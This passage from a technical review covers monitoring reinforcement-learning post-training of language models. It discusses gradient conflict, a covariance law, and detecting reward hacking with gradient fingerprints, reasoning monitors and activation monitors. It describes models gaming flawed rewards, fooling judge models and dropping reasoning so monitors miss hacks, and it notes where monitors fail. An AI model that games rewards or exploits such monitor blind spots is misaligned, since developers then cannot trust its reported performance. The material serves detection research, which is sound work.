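Larger models can have the same problem. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model fell from 0.67 to 0.51, although an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 0.31 to 0.80. When Fang and colleagues used ordinary GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write short, correct solutions, its responses became half as long and its average accuracy fell from 65.6 to 60.7 per cent.

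In the three smaller models, the cosines between the objectives' gradients stayed mostly non-negative and approached zero during training. An alarm for gradient conflict would have stayed silent while accuracy fell. Changing the alarm's threshold wouldn't fix this. If no pair of gradients conflicts and all the weights are positive, then

$$\Big\langle g_k, \sum_j w_j g_j\Big\rangle = w_k \lVert g_k\rVert^2 + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j \langle g_k, g_j\rangle \ge 0,$$

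so to first order, a step along the summed gradient lowers no objective on that batch. The fall in accuracy must have come from something that this calculation leaves out, such as large steps, the optimiser's rescaling, or a difference between training and test problems.

The last of these is easy to check by plotting training accuracy next to test accuracy, but Lu and Jiang report only test results. The training set had only 300 problems. At 32 problems per batch, the setting in the first version of the paper, 315 steps would go through them about 34 times. The model might have kept improving on those problems while getting worse on new ones.

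The cosines may also be misleading. Accuracy and clarity both require a boxed answer, so the two rewards agree on every response without one. If the gradients came from the same batch, noise from these shared responses would push their cosine up. A positive cosine can also hide disagreement. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) compares gradients from different wordings of the same task and finds consistently positive cosines even though many entries have opposite signs. Some of these sign differences are expected, since two vectors with normally distributed entries and a cosine of 0.5 differ in sign in a third of their entries.

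### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang propose a test that needs no gradients. For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the policy's probability of response $y$ and $s(y)$ the response's combined score. They model the update as choosing a new distribution $q$ that earns a high score but stays close to $p$:

$$\max_q\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[s] - \frac{1}{\eta}\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad \text{with solution} \quad q(y) = \frac{p(y)\, e^{\eta s(y)}}{\mathbb{E}_p[e^{\eta s}]}.$$

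For a small step size $\eta$, $e^{\eta s}$ is about $1 + \eta s$, so $q(y) \approx p(y)\,[1 + \eta\,(s(y) - \bar s)]$, where $\bar s$ is the average score. The expected value of any reward $r_m$ then changes by

$$\mathbb{E}_q[r_m] - \mathbb{E}_p[r_m] \approx \eta \sum_y p(y)\, r_m(y)\,\big(s(y) - \bar s\big) = \eta\, \text{Cov}(r_m, s).$$

An objective's score rises if responses that score well on it also tend to have high combined scores, and falls if they tend to have low ones. The covariance between the two scores, averaged over prompts, predicts the change for the whole batch.

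In the earlier example with a dangerous answer, two hedges and a refusal, the centred harmlessness scores are −0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5. With equal weights, the centred totals are 0, 0.3, −0.3 and 0. Their covariance with the harmlessness scores is zero, so harmlessness should stay flat. Doubling the weight on helpfulness changes the centred totals to 0.5, 0.6, −0.6 and −0.5. The covariance is then (−0.25 − 0.25)/4 = −0.125, so harmlessness should fall.

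The covariance also splits by objective, because $\text{Cov}(r_m, \sum_k w_k r_k) = \sum_k w_k\, \text{Cov}(r_m, r_k)$. Per unit of weight, the harmlessness reward contributes +0.125 to its own rise and helpfulness contributes −0.125. A developer can split the covariance the same way for a behaviour that no reward measures, if they can label it in the training responses. With refusals labelled 1 and all other responses 0, the covariance is −0.125 with helpfulness and +0.125 with harmlessness. This gives a first estimate of which reward encourages refusals, using only scores and labels.

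### How well covariance flagged declines

The table shows test scores from runs with equal weights and the share of training prompts on which the reward had a negative covariance with the total.

| Dataset and objective | Prompts with negative covariance | Test score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH-500), accuracy | 0.0% | 0.02, peak of 0.50, then 0.36 |
| Easier mathematics (GSM8K), accuracy | 0.0% | 0.08, peak of 0.90, then 0.85 |
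| Programming (MBPP), tests passed | 0.0% | 0.57 to 0.42 |
| Summaries (XSum), coverage | 1.9% | 0.24 to 0.05 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), helpfulness | 41.6% | 0.76 to 0.72 |
| Safety prompts (PKU-SafeRLHF), helpfulness | 28.6% | 0.39 to 0.72 |

The largest declines came with almost no warning. On the summaries, coverage fell by nearly half within ten steps and later collapsed as the summaries shrank to about four tokens, even though its average covariance was slightly positive. The clearest success was on IFEval, but helpfulness there fell by only 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs. Its average covariance was also slightly positive, so the law, read strictly, would have predicted a small rise.

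For helpfulness on the safety prompts, the average covariance was a false alarm. It was just below zero, but the helpfulness score nearly doubled. Averaging over the whole run may hide an early period of positive covariance, because covariance shrinks once an objective stops improving. In the GSM8K run, the accuracy covariance averaged 0.057 while accuracy was rising and 0.009 afterwards. Developers should therefore look at covariance over short windows.

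Lu and Jiang attribute the missed declines to the fact that the law describes only a single step. This can't be the whole explanation, because if positive covariance meant a small rise at every step, the rises would add up over the run. Something the law leaves out must have lowered the scores repeatedly.

### Using covariance to adjust the weights

The first version of the paper used covariance to control training through a method called CTWA, which the revision renames COVER. After each update, it calculates the covariance between each reward and the response's clipped contribution to the update. It then keeps a running average, $\bar c_m$, and compares it with a target, $c_m^*$:

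$$u_m \leftarrow u_m + \eta_\lambda \max(0,\; c_m^* - \bar c_m), \qquad \lambda_m = e^{u_m}.$$

The weight $\lambda_m$ rises while the covariance is below the target and never falls, although its share of the total can fall. At the first version's learning rate of 0.05, a weight whose covariance stayed at 0.10 against a target of 0.15 would rise by 0.25 per cent per step, or 28 per cent over 100 steps.

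The February paper reported that CTWA gave the most balanced results with a covariance target of 0.15 for accuracy. The October version repeated that setting with three seeds and found no benefit, with a final accuracy of 0.351 compared with 0.358 for the weighted sum. A target of 0.40 raised final accuracy to 0.435, but accuracy then held 74 per cent of the total weight and responses became longer. The covariance never reached targets of 0.20 or above, so COVER raised the accuracy weight at every step. A preset schedule of rising weights might have done as well without measuring the covariance.

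COVER reduced the gradual decline in programming from 0.141 to 0.090, with some loss of conciseness. For the summaries, it doubled coverage's share of the weight by the end of training, but coverage still ended at 0.05. On the 7-billion-parameter model, only a target of 0.10 both reliably reduced the drop in accuracy and left the final score above the weighted sum's.

### Spillover between responses and prompts

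Covariance and gradients can disagree because the covariance law assumes that each response's probability can be adjusted separately. A network's responses share parameters, so raising the probability of one changes the probabilities of others. By the earlier identity, the inner product between an objective's gradient and the total gradient is $a_m^\top K a / N^2$, where $a_m$ and $a$ hold the centred scores and $K$ holds the inner products between response gradients. If the response gradients all have the same squared length $c$ and are at right angles to each other, this reduces to $c\,\text{Cov}(r_m, s)/N$, which has the same sign as the covariance.

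In the four-response example with equal weights, harmlessness has zero covariance with the total. Suppose the dangerous answer and the more helpful hedge have gradients with a similarity of 0.8, and so do the refusal and the less helpful hedge. Reinforcing the more helpful hedge then also makes the dangerous answer more likely, and discouraging the less helpful one makes the refusal less likely. $a_m^\top K a$ is +0.42 for helpfulness and −0.24 for harmlessness, so harmlessness falls more than half as fast as helpfulness rises, which would not be visible in the reward logs.

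Spillover between prompts can reverse the predicted direction. Suppose a batch has one easy problem and one hard problem, with two sampled answers to each, and accuracy has a weight of 1.2 and conciseness a weight of 1.

| Answer | Accuracy | Conciseness | Centred accuracy | Centred total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, short | 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Easy problem, long | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hard problem, short | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
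| Hard problem, long | 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.1 |

Accuracy has a positive average covariance with the total, 0.025, so the law predicts a rise. But if the two problems' short answers have a similarity of 0.4, and their long answers do too, $a_m^\top K a$ changes from +0.1 to −0.1. Training on the easy problem makes the model's answers shorter on the hard problem too. With 100 easy problems and one hard problem, any similarity above 0.002 would make $a_m^\top K a$ negative.

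This might explain the falling accuracy in the Qwen2.5 runs. The non-negative cosines are evidence against it, unless noise from shared responses hid the conflict. Comparing gradients from separate halves of the batch would test the idea, because every term in the comparison would then pair gradients from different prompts.

Theoretical work on training dynamics describes the same effect. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on reducing unnecessary refusals, estimates how training on one prompt changes the answer to another. It multiplies the error on the first prompt by a kernel, a matrix that measures how much the two prompts' outputs depend on the same parameters. To simplify the calculation, it considers only the first token of each response. *TraPO* (2025) applies a similar kernel to whole responses under GRPO. It assumes that correct answers to similar questions have a positive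 kernel value and that correct and incorrect answers have nearly perpendicular gradients. Spillover is mostly helpful under that assumption, but the short answers in the table would violate the assumption.

Spillover can also favour the model's most common response. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the *squeezing effect*, in which discouraging an unlikely response moves probability from other unlikely responses to the most likely one. Suppose 14 of 16 samples are the same stock answer, one is a more careful answer with an equal score, and one is bad. The covariance law predicts that the probabilities of the stock and careful answers will grow by the same proportion. But in a simple model with one adjustable number (a *logit*) for each distinct answer, the gradient reinforces the stock answer 14 times and the careful one once. If the stock answer's logit rises by 0.875,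 the careful answer's probability falls from 6.3 to 3.0 per cent.

### Comparing the signals

The costs in the table assume the training setup from the earlier cost example, with one gradient sketch per response.

| Signal | What it shows | When | Extra cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward | Whether the combined score rises | After the update | None | Declines that other rewards outweigh |
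| Curve for each reward | Which objective falls | After the update | None | The cause, and flaws in the reward |
| Covariance | How each reward favours any scored quality | Before the update | Almost none | Spillover and the effects of large steps |
| Per-objective gradients | Spillover, losses without scores, and probe behaviours | Before the update, but often after averaging many steps | 30% of a measured step | Curvature, and effects smaller than the noise |
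| Held-out evaluations | Behaviour on new prompts | After the update, at intervals | Sampling and scoring | The cause, and untested behaviours |
| Activation probes | Changes in chosen traits | After the update | A forward pass over the probe text | The cause, and traits without a probe |

Measuring a gradient before the update doesn't guarantee an earlier warning than the accuracy curve gives. Suppose training accuracy falls from 0.50 to 0.36 over 100 steps, with 512 responses per step. One pass through 300 problems takes about nine steps, and accuracy over a pass has a standard error of at most 0.007. The decline would be clear after three more passes, or about 28 steps. The running average of gradients described earlier is equivalent to averaging about 19 measurements, so even a developer who measured every step would gain little time. A developer who measured one step in twenty would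 detect the decline later than with the accuracy curve.

In the helpfulness and harmlessness runs by Fang and colleagues, logged scores distinguished good runs from worse ones more clearly than cosines did. The cosines were mostly positive in all four versions of their method, but the two that balanced gradient lengths had visibly higher reward curves from the middle of training on. Helpfulness advantages, which can be measured without a backward pass, also stayed larger in those two versions, with a typical size of 0.86 to 0.89 over the last 20 steps, compared with about 0.52 in the other two.

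Lu and colleagues compared gradients with held-out scores as ways to steer training. Besides the gradient-based weighting described earlier, they tested a method that multiplies all the rewards when a new checkpoint's trade-off on validation problems is one that no earlier checkpoint matched. With GRPO and weights that favoured accuracy, this validation method averaged 85.0 per cent accuracy with 619 tokens, compared with 83.6 per cent and 650 tokens for the gradient method. The learning-rate schedules differed, so these results aren't directly comparable. When both methods used the same schedule on a database-programming task, the gradient method gave the best overall trade-offs.

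Gradient norms contain information that reward logs lack, but it may not be useful. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) trained three models on mixtures of tasks and recorded a gradient for each task, rather than for each reward. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared gradient norm for programming was up to 15 times that for mathematics. Larger advantages went with larger gradients within a task, but rewards, advantages and response lengths didn't explain the differences between tasks.

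The tasks with larger gradients didn't improve faster. Programming had the largest gradients but some of the smallest gains. When Wu and colleagues sampled more often from tasks with large gradients, the Qwen model's average score fell from 62.0 to 60.5 per cent on four varied tasks and from 69.7 to 66.0 per cent on three mathematics tasks. Noise could explain part of this, since it makes the measured gradient large even when the true gradient is small.

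Activations can sometimes reveal a vulnerable skill when the overall cosine between task gradients doesn't. In *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming, mathematics, question answering and creative writing in turn. Mathematics accuracy fell from 66.5 to 59.9 per cent during the question-answering stage and to 57.7 per cent during creative writing. In a separate run on all four tasks together, the cosine between the mathematics and question-answering gradients stayed close to zero.

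For each task, they also identified the most active tenth of neurons in each layer. Of the neurons in either the mathematics or the question-answering group, 52 per cent were in both, the highest overlap of any pair. Creative writing overlapped with the other tasks by 26 to 30 per cent. This measurement needs only forward passes, but with four tasks the match between overlap and damage could be a coincidence. Gradients were still useful, since cosines for single modules showed consistent conflict that was averaged out in the full-model cosine.

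Ding and colleagues also explain why first-order measures can fail after training on a task has converged. Near the best point for that task, its gradient is almost zero, so an inner product predicts almost no damage from any later update, even though the damage from curvature can still be large. At the checkpoint after mathematics training, curvature along part of the later update was four to seven times that along matched random directions. The accuracy peaks in the Qwen2.5 runs could be a similar case. A developer who sees an objective level off should therefore trust held-out tests over a gradient measure that predicts little damage.

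### Where gradients should help

Separate gradients have their clearest advantage over reward curves when the rewards apply to different prompts, as helpfulness and safety did in DeepSeek's run, because the covariance between the rewards then can't be computed. Scoring every response with both reward models would make it computable, but only within each prompt. It wouldn't show whether training the model to refuse questions about weapons also makes it refuse questions about kitchen knives. The inner product between the safety gradient and a probe gradient from harmless questions measures this effect. It may be hard to detect, since Zhu and colleagues found that updates from different tasks were almost perpendicular.

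Auxiliary losses are only a partial reason to separate gradients. A KL penalty has no reward score, but a developer can treat the log ratio in its gradient as one and calculate its covariance with every reward. This doesn't work for a value loss that shares parameters with the policy, or for a loss that trains the model to imitate text it didn't write. Measuring how these two losses affect the other objectives requires gradients or a separate training run.

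When no reward measures a behaviour, the choice of method depends on where the behaviour appears. If it appears in the training responses, the natural first step is to label them and calculate covariances. If it appears only on other prompts, held-out evaluations show whether it is changing, and probe gradients can suggest which objective is responsible.

Developers have little reason to compute separate gradients when two rewards rank the responses to each prompt almost identically, or when a reward gives every response the same score, because they can already see both in the logs. They can also predict conflict when two rewards are strongly opposed on the same responses, unless the response gradients are very uneven. If a developer only wants to know whether an objective has fallen, its reward curve and a held-out test are enough.

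### What a fair comparison would need

The evidence against gradient alarms is still narrow. Nearly all the interference in the 30 mathematics runs came from two versions of one model, so those runs provide far fewer than 30 independent tests. Lu and Jiang also chose mostly rule-based rewards, to avoid scoring errors from learned reward models. Their helpfulness rewards count words up to a limit, and their harmlessness reward comes from a toxic-language classifier that scored the responses at 0.999 before training. Results with these rewards are weak evidence about a reward model that gives continuously varying scores and may have flaws a policy can exploit.

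A better study would log every signal in the same runs without using any of them to change training. It would include learned rewards, larger models and objectives with separate prompts, and compute gradients on separate halves of each batch. Retraining without one objective would show whether the signals had identified the right cause. The researchers would need about 80 runs with a real decline for each detector to tell one that catches 80 per cent of declines from one that catches 60 per cent. Testing both detectors on the same runs could reduce that number. The researchers would also need runs without a decline to count false alarms.

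Signals that take little compute, such as reward curves, should get as much tuning as the gradient monitor. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* repeats the criticism that specialised multi-task optimisers looked good because researchers compared them with poorly tuned baselines. A gradient monitor could likewise look better than a reward curve because the curve's threshold or smoothing window was badly chosen.

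Both methods should also get the same amount of compute. In the earlier example, sketching the gradients of 512 responses adds 30 per cent to the time a step takes, while sampling and scoring 512 responses takes 70 per cent of the original time. Each gradient measurement therefore takes as long as sampling and scoring about 220 held-out responses. In the time needed for twenty measurements, one could sample and score about 4,400 responses, enough to estimate a 5 per cent refusal rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points.

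## Catching reward hacking early

Monitoring each reward's gradient separately could help a developer catch reward hacking early. If a hack raises one reward and lowers another, their gradients oppose each other, and the developer could notice this while total reward is still rising. But separate gradients show no conflict when a hack exploits a flaw inside a single reward or satisfies every reward at once.

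### Hacks that a split exposes or misses

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, neatly formatted, wrong answers, which raised the combined format and length reward from 1.19 to 1.88 out of a possible 2.

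Suppose one of four responses is correct but long and badly formatted, and the other three are short, well formatted and wrong. The correct answer's centred scores are +0.75 for accuracy, −0.75 for format and −0.75 for length, so the update discourages it. The accuracy gradient for this group is the exact opposite of the format gradient, whatever the gradients of the individual responses are. Once the hack has taken over and all four responses are short, well formatted and wrong, each reward gives them the same score, so all the gradients are zero and the conflict disappears.

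A developer could notice this hack without gradients, because the accuracy curve fell by two thirds in five steps. Yuan and colleagues propose a remedy that also uses only logged rewards and raises the weights of those that lag behind, fluctuate or stop improving. Training with fixed weights lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.9 to 37.5 per cent, while training with the remedy instead raised it to 60.7 per cent, although fewer answers had the right format than with fixed weights.

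A flaw inside one reward is harder to expose. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built an accuracy reward that accepts any negative number as well as the correct answer. If a group contains one correct answer, one hack and two failures, the centred scores are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. Because the correct answer and the hack have the same score, the accuracy gradient reinforces them equally, and splitting the gradient by reward cannot separate them.

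The covariance law predicts that the probabilities of two responses with equal scores grow by the same factor, so training should not change the share of hacks among rewarded answers. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, found that real training departs from this because prompts share parameters. They trained a very small transformer on 64 multiplication problems, rewarding one wrong answer to each as well as the right one. Before training, about 13 per cent of the rewarded answers were wrong. When the rewarded wrong answer was different for each problem, training reduced this share to 2.5 per cent. When it was the same for all 64, the share ended at 16 per cent, with a standard error of 5 points, and at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 points. In a control model with separate parameters for each problem, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference.

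Their explanation is that each problem makes a kind of wrong answer more likely on the other problems if the checker accepts it, and less likely if the checker rejects it. The reward curve alone doesn't show how many prompts share a flaw. That number can matter a lot, since two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart.

The most troublesome hacks satisfy every reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses coding environments where a program earns 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing either the real tests or a weaker check that it can satisfy without solving the problem. A hacked program earns the same 3.5 as an honest one. Both rewards favour the hacked program over one that fails, so their gradients can agree throughout the run, and a developer might take that agreement as a good sign.

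More varied rewards make such hacks less likely. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends breaking a complex goal into explicit facets, so that high reward depends less on exploitable correlations. A hack that scores well on three rewards may score poorly on a fourth. If the developer logs that fourth reward at zero weight, however, its curve would reveal the problem without any gradients.

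### Why early detection is hard

Even when the rewards disagree about a hack, the disagreement is faint while the hack is rare. Lu and Jiang analyse a simplified model that gives only two responses to a prompt. Call one honest and the other a hack, and let $p$ be the probability of the hack and $\Delta$ its advantage in total score. Under the idealised update behind the covariance law, with step size $\eta$,

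$$\log\frac{p_{t+1}}{1-p_{t+1}} = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} + \eta\Delta.$$

The log-odds of the hack rise by the same amount at every step. Suppose another objective scores the hack lower than the honest response by $\delta$. Its covariance with the total score is

$$\text{Cov} = -\,p(1-p)\,\delta\,\Delta,$$

which is close to zero when nearly all the responses are of one kind. The table uses $\eta\Delta = 0.2$.

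| Hack's share of responses | Steps since 1% | Covariance, relative to its peak | Groups of 16 that contain both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 4% | 15% |
| 10% | 12 | 36% | 81% |
| 50% | 23 | 100% | Nearly all |
| 90% | 34 | 36% | 81% |

The inner product of the gradients is weaker still. If the model has one adjustable logit for each response, the inner product between the objective's gradient and the total gradient is proportional to $p^2(1-p)^2$. When $p$ is 1 per cent, it is only 0.16 per cent of its peak. The cosine is −1 for every $p$ in this two-response model, but real responses differ in many other ways, and noise from those differences would hide such a small component.

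Sampling makes the hack harder to catch early. When 1 per cent of responses contain the hack, 85 per cent of groups of 16 have no examples of it and so provide no information about it. A batch of 512 responses contains about five hacks. The running average described earlier needs 19 steps, and even if the developer measured every step, the hack would grow from 1 to 31 per cent of responses in that time.

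Real hacks may grow at a different rate. With plain gradient ascent on the two logits, the rise from 1 to 10 per cent takes about seven times as long as the rise from 10 to 50 per cent, because a rare response contributes little to the gradient. GRPO's normalisation has the opposite effect, because it gives rare hacks a larger advantage. If one response in a group of 16 is a hack and the others all score equally low, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87, compared with +1 when half the group are hacks.

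### Gradient fingerprints of single responses

The strongest evidence that gradients can detect hacking comes from a method that splits the training signal by response, not by objective. Wang and colleagues, whose compressed gradients appeared in the discussion of costs, call it GRIFT, for gradient fingerprint. No reward enters the gradients, which show only how the parameters would have to change to make each response more likely. The method has five steps:

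1. Sample responses from a training checkpoint.
2. Compute each response's gradient for the ordinary prediction loss, using the selected layers, adapters and projection described earlier, and scale it to length 1. The result is the response's fingerprint.
3. Divide the fingerprints into two clusters with *k-means*, which assigns each one to the nearer of two centres.
4. Inspect the 16 responses closest to each centre, and treat the cluster with more honest responses as the honest one. A strong language model stood in for the human inspector in the experiments.
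5. Score every response by its distances from the two centres.

Wang and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. In BigMath, the prompt for each mathematics problem contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. The second task was coding, and its prompts contained a similar hint. In both tasks, a response counted as a hack if it was correct with the true hint but failed when the researchers substituted a wrong one. The third task, AR-LSAT, consists of multiple-choice logic questions, which a model can answer correctly through faulty reasoning. For this task, a judge model decided which responses were hacks.

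One comparison method was a chain-of-thought monitor, a language model that reads the trained model's written reasoning and judges whether it is honest. The other was TRACE, the method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, which assumes that exploiting a loophole takes less reasoning than solving the problem. TRACE cuts off the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer immediately, and records the average reward at each point. A model that can earn the reward after only a little reasoning gets a high TRACE score.

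The table gives approximate F1 scores. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task | GRIFT | TRACE | Chain-of-thought monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LSAT logic questions | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Coding | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| BigMath, early checkpoints | 0.77 | At most 0.53 | At most 0.43 |

TRACE did much better in its original tests, where its F1 on BigMath was close to 1, against about 0.7 for a chain-of-thought monitor. The timing of those tests probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues, who developed TRACE, started testing it on BigMath only after the hacking model's reward had overtaken an honest model's, when the shortcut was already well established. TRACE also works by cutting written reasoning short, and one of their smaller coding models stopped writing any reasoning when it learned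 to hack.

GRIFT's results on BigMath changed quickly during training. The next table compares GRIFT with clustering the model's activations from the same layers, which needs no backward pass, and with clustering a text embedding of each response.

| Training step | GRIFT | Activations | Text embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
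| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

By step 20, hacks made up 92 per cent of responses. Wang and colleagues attribute the collapse to k-means, which tends to produce clusters of similar size. They consider it a minor problem, because detecting hacks that late has little practical use. But the same weakness should appear when hacks are rare. If 1 per cent of responses are hacks, k-means will probably divide the honest ones by topic or style, and the 32 inspected responses may include no hacks.

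The "early" checkpoints don't test whether GRIFT can find hacks when they first appear, because hacks were already common. In the paper's comparison of surface features, 109 of the 370 BigMath responses from step 5 were hacks, or 29 per cent. At that share, the covariance signal in the two-response model is already at 83 per cent of its peak. GRIFT did find hacks before they dominated, which is useful.

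The small inspection is also a poor measure of how much of the honest cluster is actually honest. On the coding task, the inspecting model labelled 94 to 100 per cent of its sampled responses honest, but the test with wrong hints put the honest share of the whole cluster at only 55 to 59 per cent. The inspection picked the better cluster each time, but a developer who relied on its figures would have missed many hacks.

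GRIFT was still good enough to improve training. Wang and colleagues stopped each run before hacks dominated, sampled new responses, kept those with correct final answers, and fine-tuned the model on a selection of them. The table gives accuracy without help from the hints.

| Selection method | BigMath | Coding | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
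| TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| GRIFT | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Continued training without filtering | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |

Training on prompts without hints reached 48.4 per cent on BigMath and 36.5 per cent on coding, so filtering recovered only part of the loss. Of the BigMath responses that GRIFT selected, 88 per cent passed the test with wrong hints, compared with 71 per cent for TRACE.

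### Splitting by response and by objective

A developer could combine GRIFT's clusters with the split by reward. If $a_{k,i}$ is the weight that objective $k$ gives response $i$, and $c$ is one of the clusters, then

$$g_k = \sum_c g_{k,c}, \qquad g_{k,c} = \frac1N \sum_{i \in c} a_{k,i}\, s_i.$$

Each reward now has one gradient from apparently honest responses and another from suspected hacks. Both can be computed from the response sketches described earlier, without additional backward passes. The sketches have to keep their original lengths because scaled fingerprints like GRIFT's don't add up to the actual update.

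Suppose a group contains an honest correct answer, a hack and two failures. The accuracy reward gives both the honest answer and the hack a centred score of +0.5. A conciseness reward favours the hack and one of the failures, so it gives the honest answer −0.5 and the hack +0.5. In total, the honest answer gets 0 and the hack gets +1. The accuracy reward reinforces the hack, but the conciseness reward raises the hack's total above the honest answer's. Neither GRIFT nor a split by objective would show this on its own.

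Once the responses have cluster labels, though, the developer can add up these scores without computing $g_{k,c}$. The combined gradients would be useful mainly for measuring spillover, such as whether reinforcing suspected hacks on one set of prompts makes similar answers more likely on another. No published study appears to have tried this, and any clustering mistakes would carry over into the measurements.

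### The length and direction of the whole gradient

Developers may not need to split the gradient at all if its total length already gives a warning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the reward, where a small change to the response changes the score a great deal. Their method, gradient regularisation, steers training away from such peaks by penalising the squared length of the gradient:

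$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\, \lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2.$$

They estimate the penalty's effect by taking a small step along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two gradients. In one mathematics run, this lengthened the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, compared with 7.4 seconds for sampling the responses.

They tested the method on school-level mathematics with a small language model as the judge. Without regularisation, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to fool the judge, and its true accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 per cent. Final accuracy was 55.5 per cent with a KL penalty and 67.8 per cent with gradient regularisation. With rule-based rewards for correctness and format, an unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter model focused too much on format and reached 52.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 56.2 per cent with regularisation.

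In an unregularised run with a language model as the judge, the total gradient norm rose as the hacking began. Training software already logs this norm, so any method based on separate gradients should have to outperform it. The norm also rises for harmless reasons. When Ackermann and colleagues periodically reset the reference model in a summarisation run, the norm spiked after each reset while the reward climbed, then fell as the reward levelled off. They also warn that a reward could have a flat peak in the wrong place, where a low norm would be falsely reassuring and the penalty could even encourage hacking.

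Gradient regularisation may protect against reward hacking only temporarily. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on BigMath with answers hidden in the prompts. After one pass through the data, true reward was 0.39 with gradient regularisation and 0.19 with ordinary training. After two passes, it was zero for both. The paper's own method, which restricts updates to directions learned from a short period of supervised training on clean data, kept true reward above 0.5 for both passes.

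They also compared the main direction of the accumulated parameter change at steps 20 and 80. The similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.8 in a clean run and roughly 0.2 lower in a hacking run. This is evidence that hacking changes the direction of learning, but the comparison came too late to serve as a warning, because ordinary training had nearly maximised the flawed reward within about 50 steps.

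### Monitoring activations and forecasting onset

A developer who can anticipate the kind of hack can prepare a monitor before the hack appears. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) did this with activations in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*. They had one language model write honest and hacked solutions to coding problems, then ran the text through GPT-OSS-20B, a model that almost never hacked. They trained a small network on the resulting activations to compress the model's state at each token into a few numbers, predict the next state and score the current one for hacking.

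They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack during 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Given a random hacking token and a random honest one, the monitor scored the hacking token higher 99.5 per cent of the time. It flagged a response if at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. Across 553 responses, this rule caught every hack and raised 14 false alarms. Ten of those 14 contained passages about hacking, including one in which the model settled on a hack but the response ended before it gave an answer.

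The monitor detected hacks better than GRIFT did, using only forward passes, but the tasks differ and the monitor had examples of the same broad types of hack. A hack that nobody anticipated would be a harder test. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also tested the monitor on a model that already hacked often, so their results don't show how early in training it would have detected hacking. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its monitor learns only from models fine-tuned on either no hacking data or only hacking data, and is then tested on models whose training data contained 5, 10, 50 or 90 per cent hacking examples.

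SimHack forecasts hacking before the training run starts. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva define the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled responses are hacks. For each prompt, their simulator tracks the probabilities of correct, hacked and other responses. It learns from earlier runs how outcomes on one prompt change the probabilities on others. They fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight training setups of a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3 per cent, while an estimate from five real runs of each setup was off by 23.5 per cent.

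In the researchers' 325 runs, a higher initial rate of hacking didn't always bring an earlier onset. Sampling more responses per prompt could make hacks take over sooner, perhaps partly because a larger group is more likely to contain a hack. When the hack rate is 1 per cent, a group of 64 responses contains a hack 47 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a group of 16. The simulator helped the researchers order the training prompts in ways that delayed onset by 97 per cent on average.

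SimHack can't discover a new hack, because its earlier runs need labels for hacked responses. Its forecasts apply to prompts from the same pool. A developer could use it to decide when to monitor most closely, for example by measuring gradients at every step around the predicted onset instead of at one step in twenty throughout training. They should start well before the predicted onset, since by SimHack's definition half the responses are already hacks at that point.

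### False alarms and thresholds

A monitor that rarely misjudges a response can still produce mostly false flags when hacks are rare. Suppose it flags every hack and 3 per cent of honest responses. In a batch of 512 responses, it would produce about 5 correct flags and 15 false ones if 1 per cent of the responses were hacks, and about 51 correct flags and 14 false ones if 10 per cent were.

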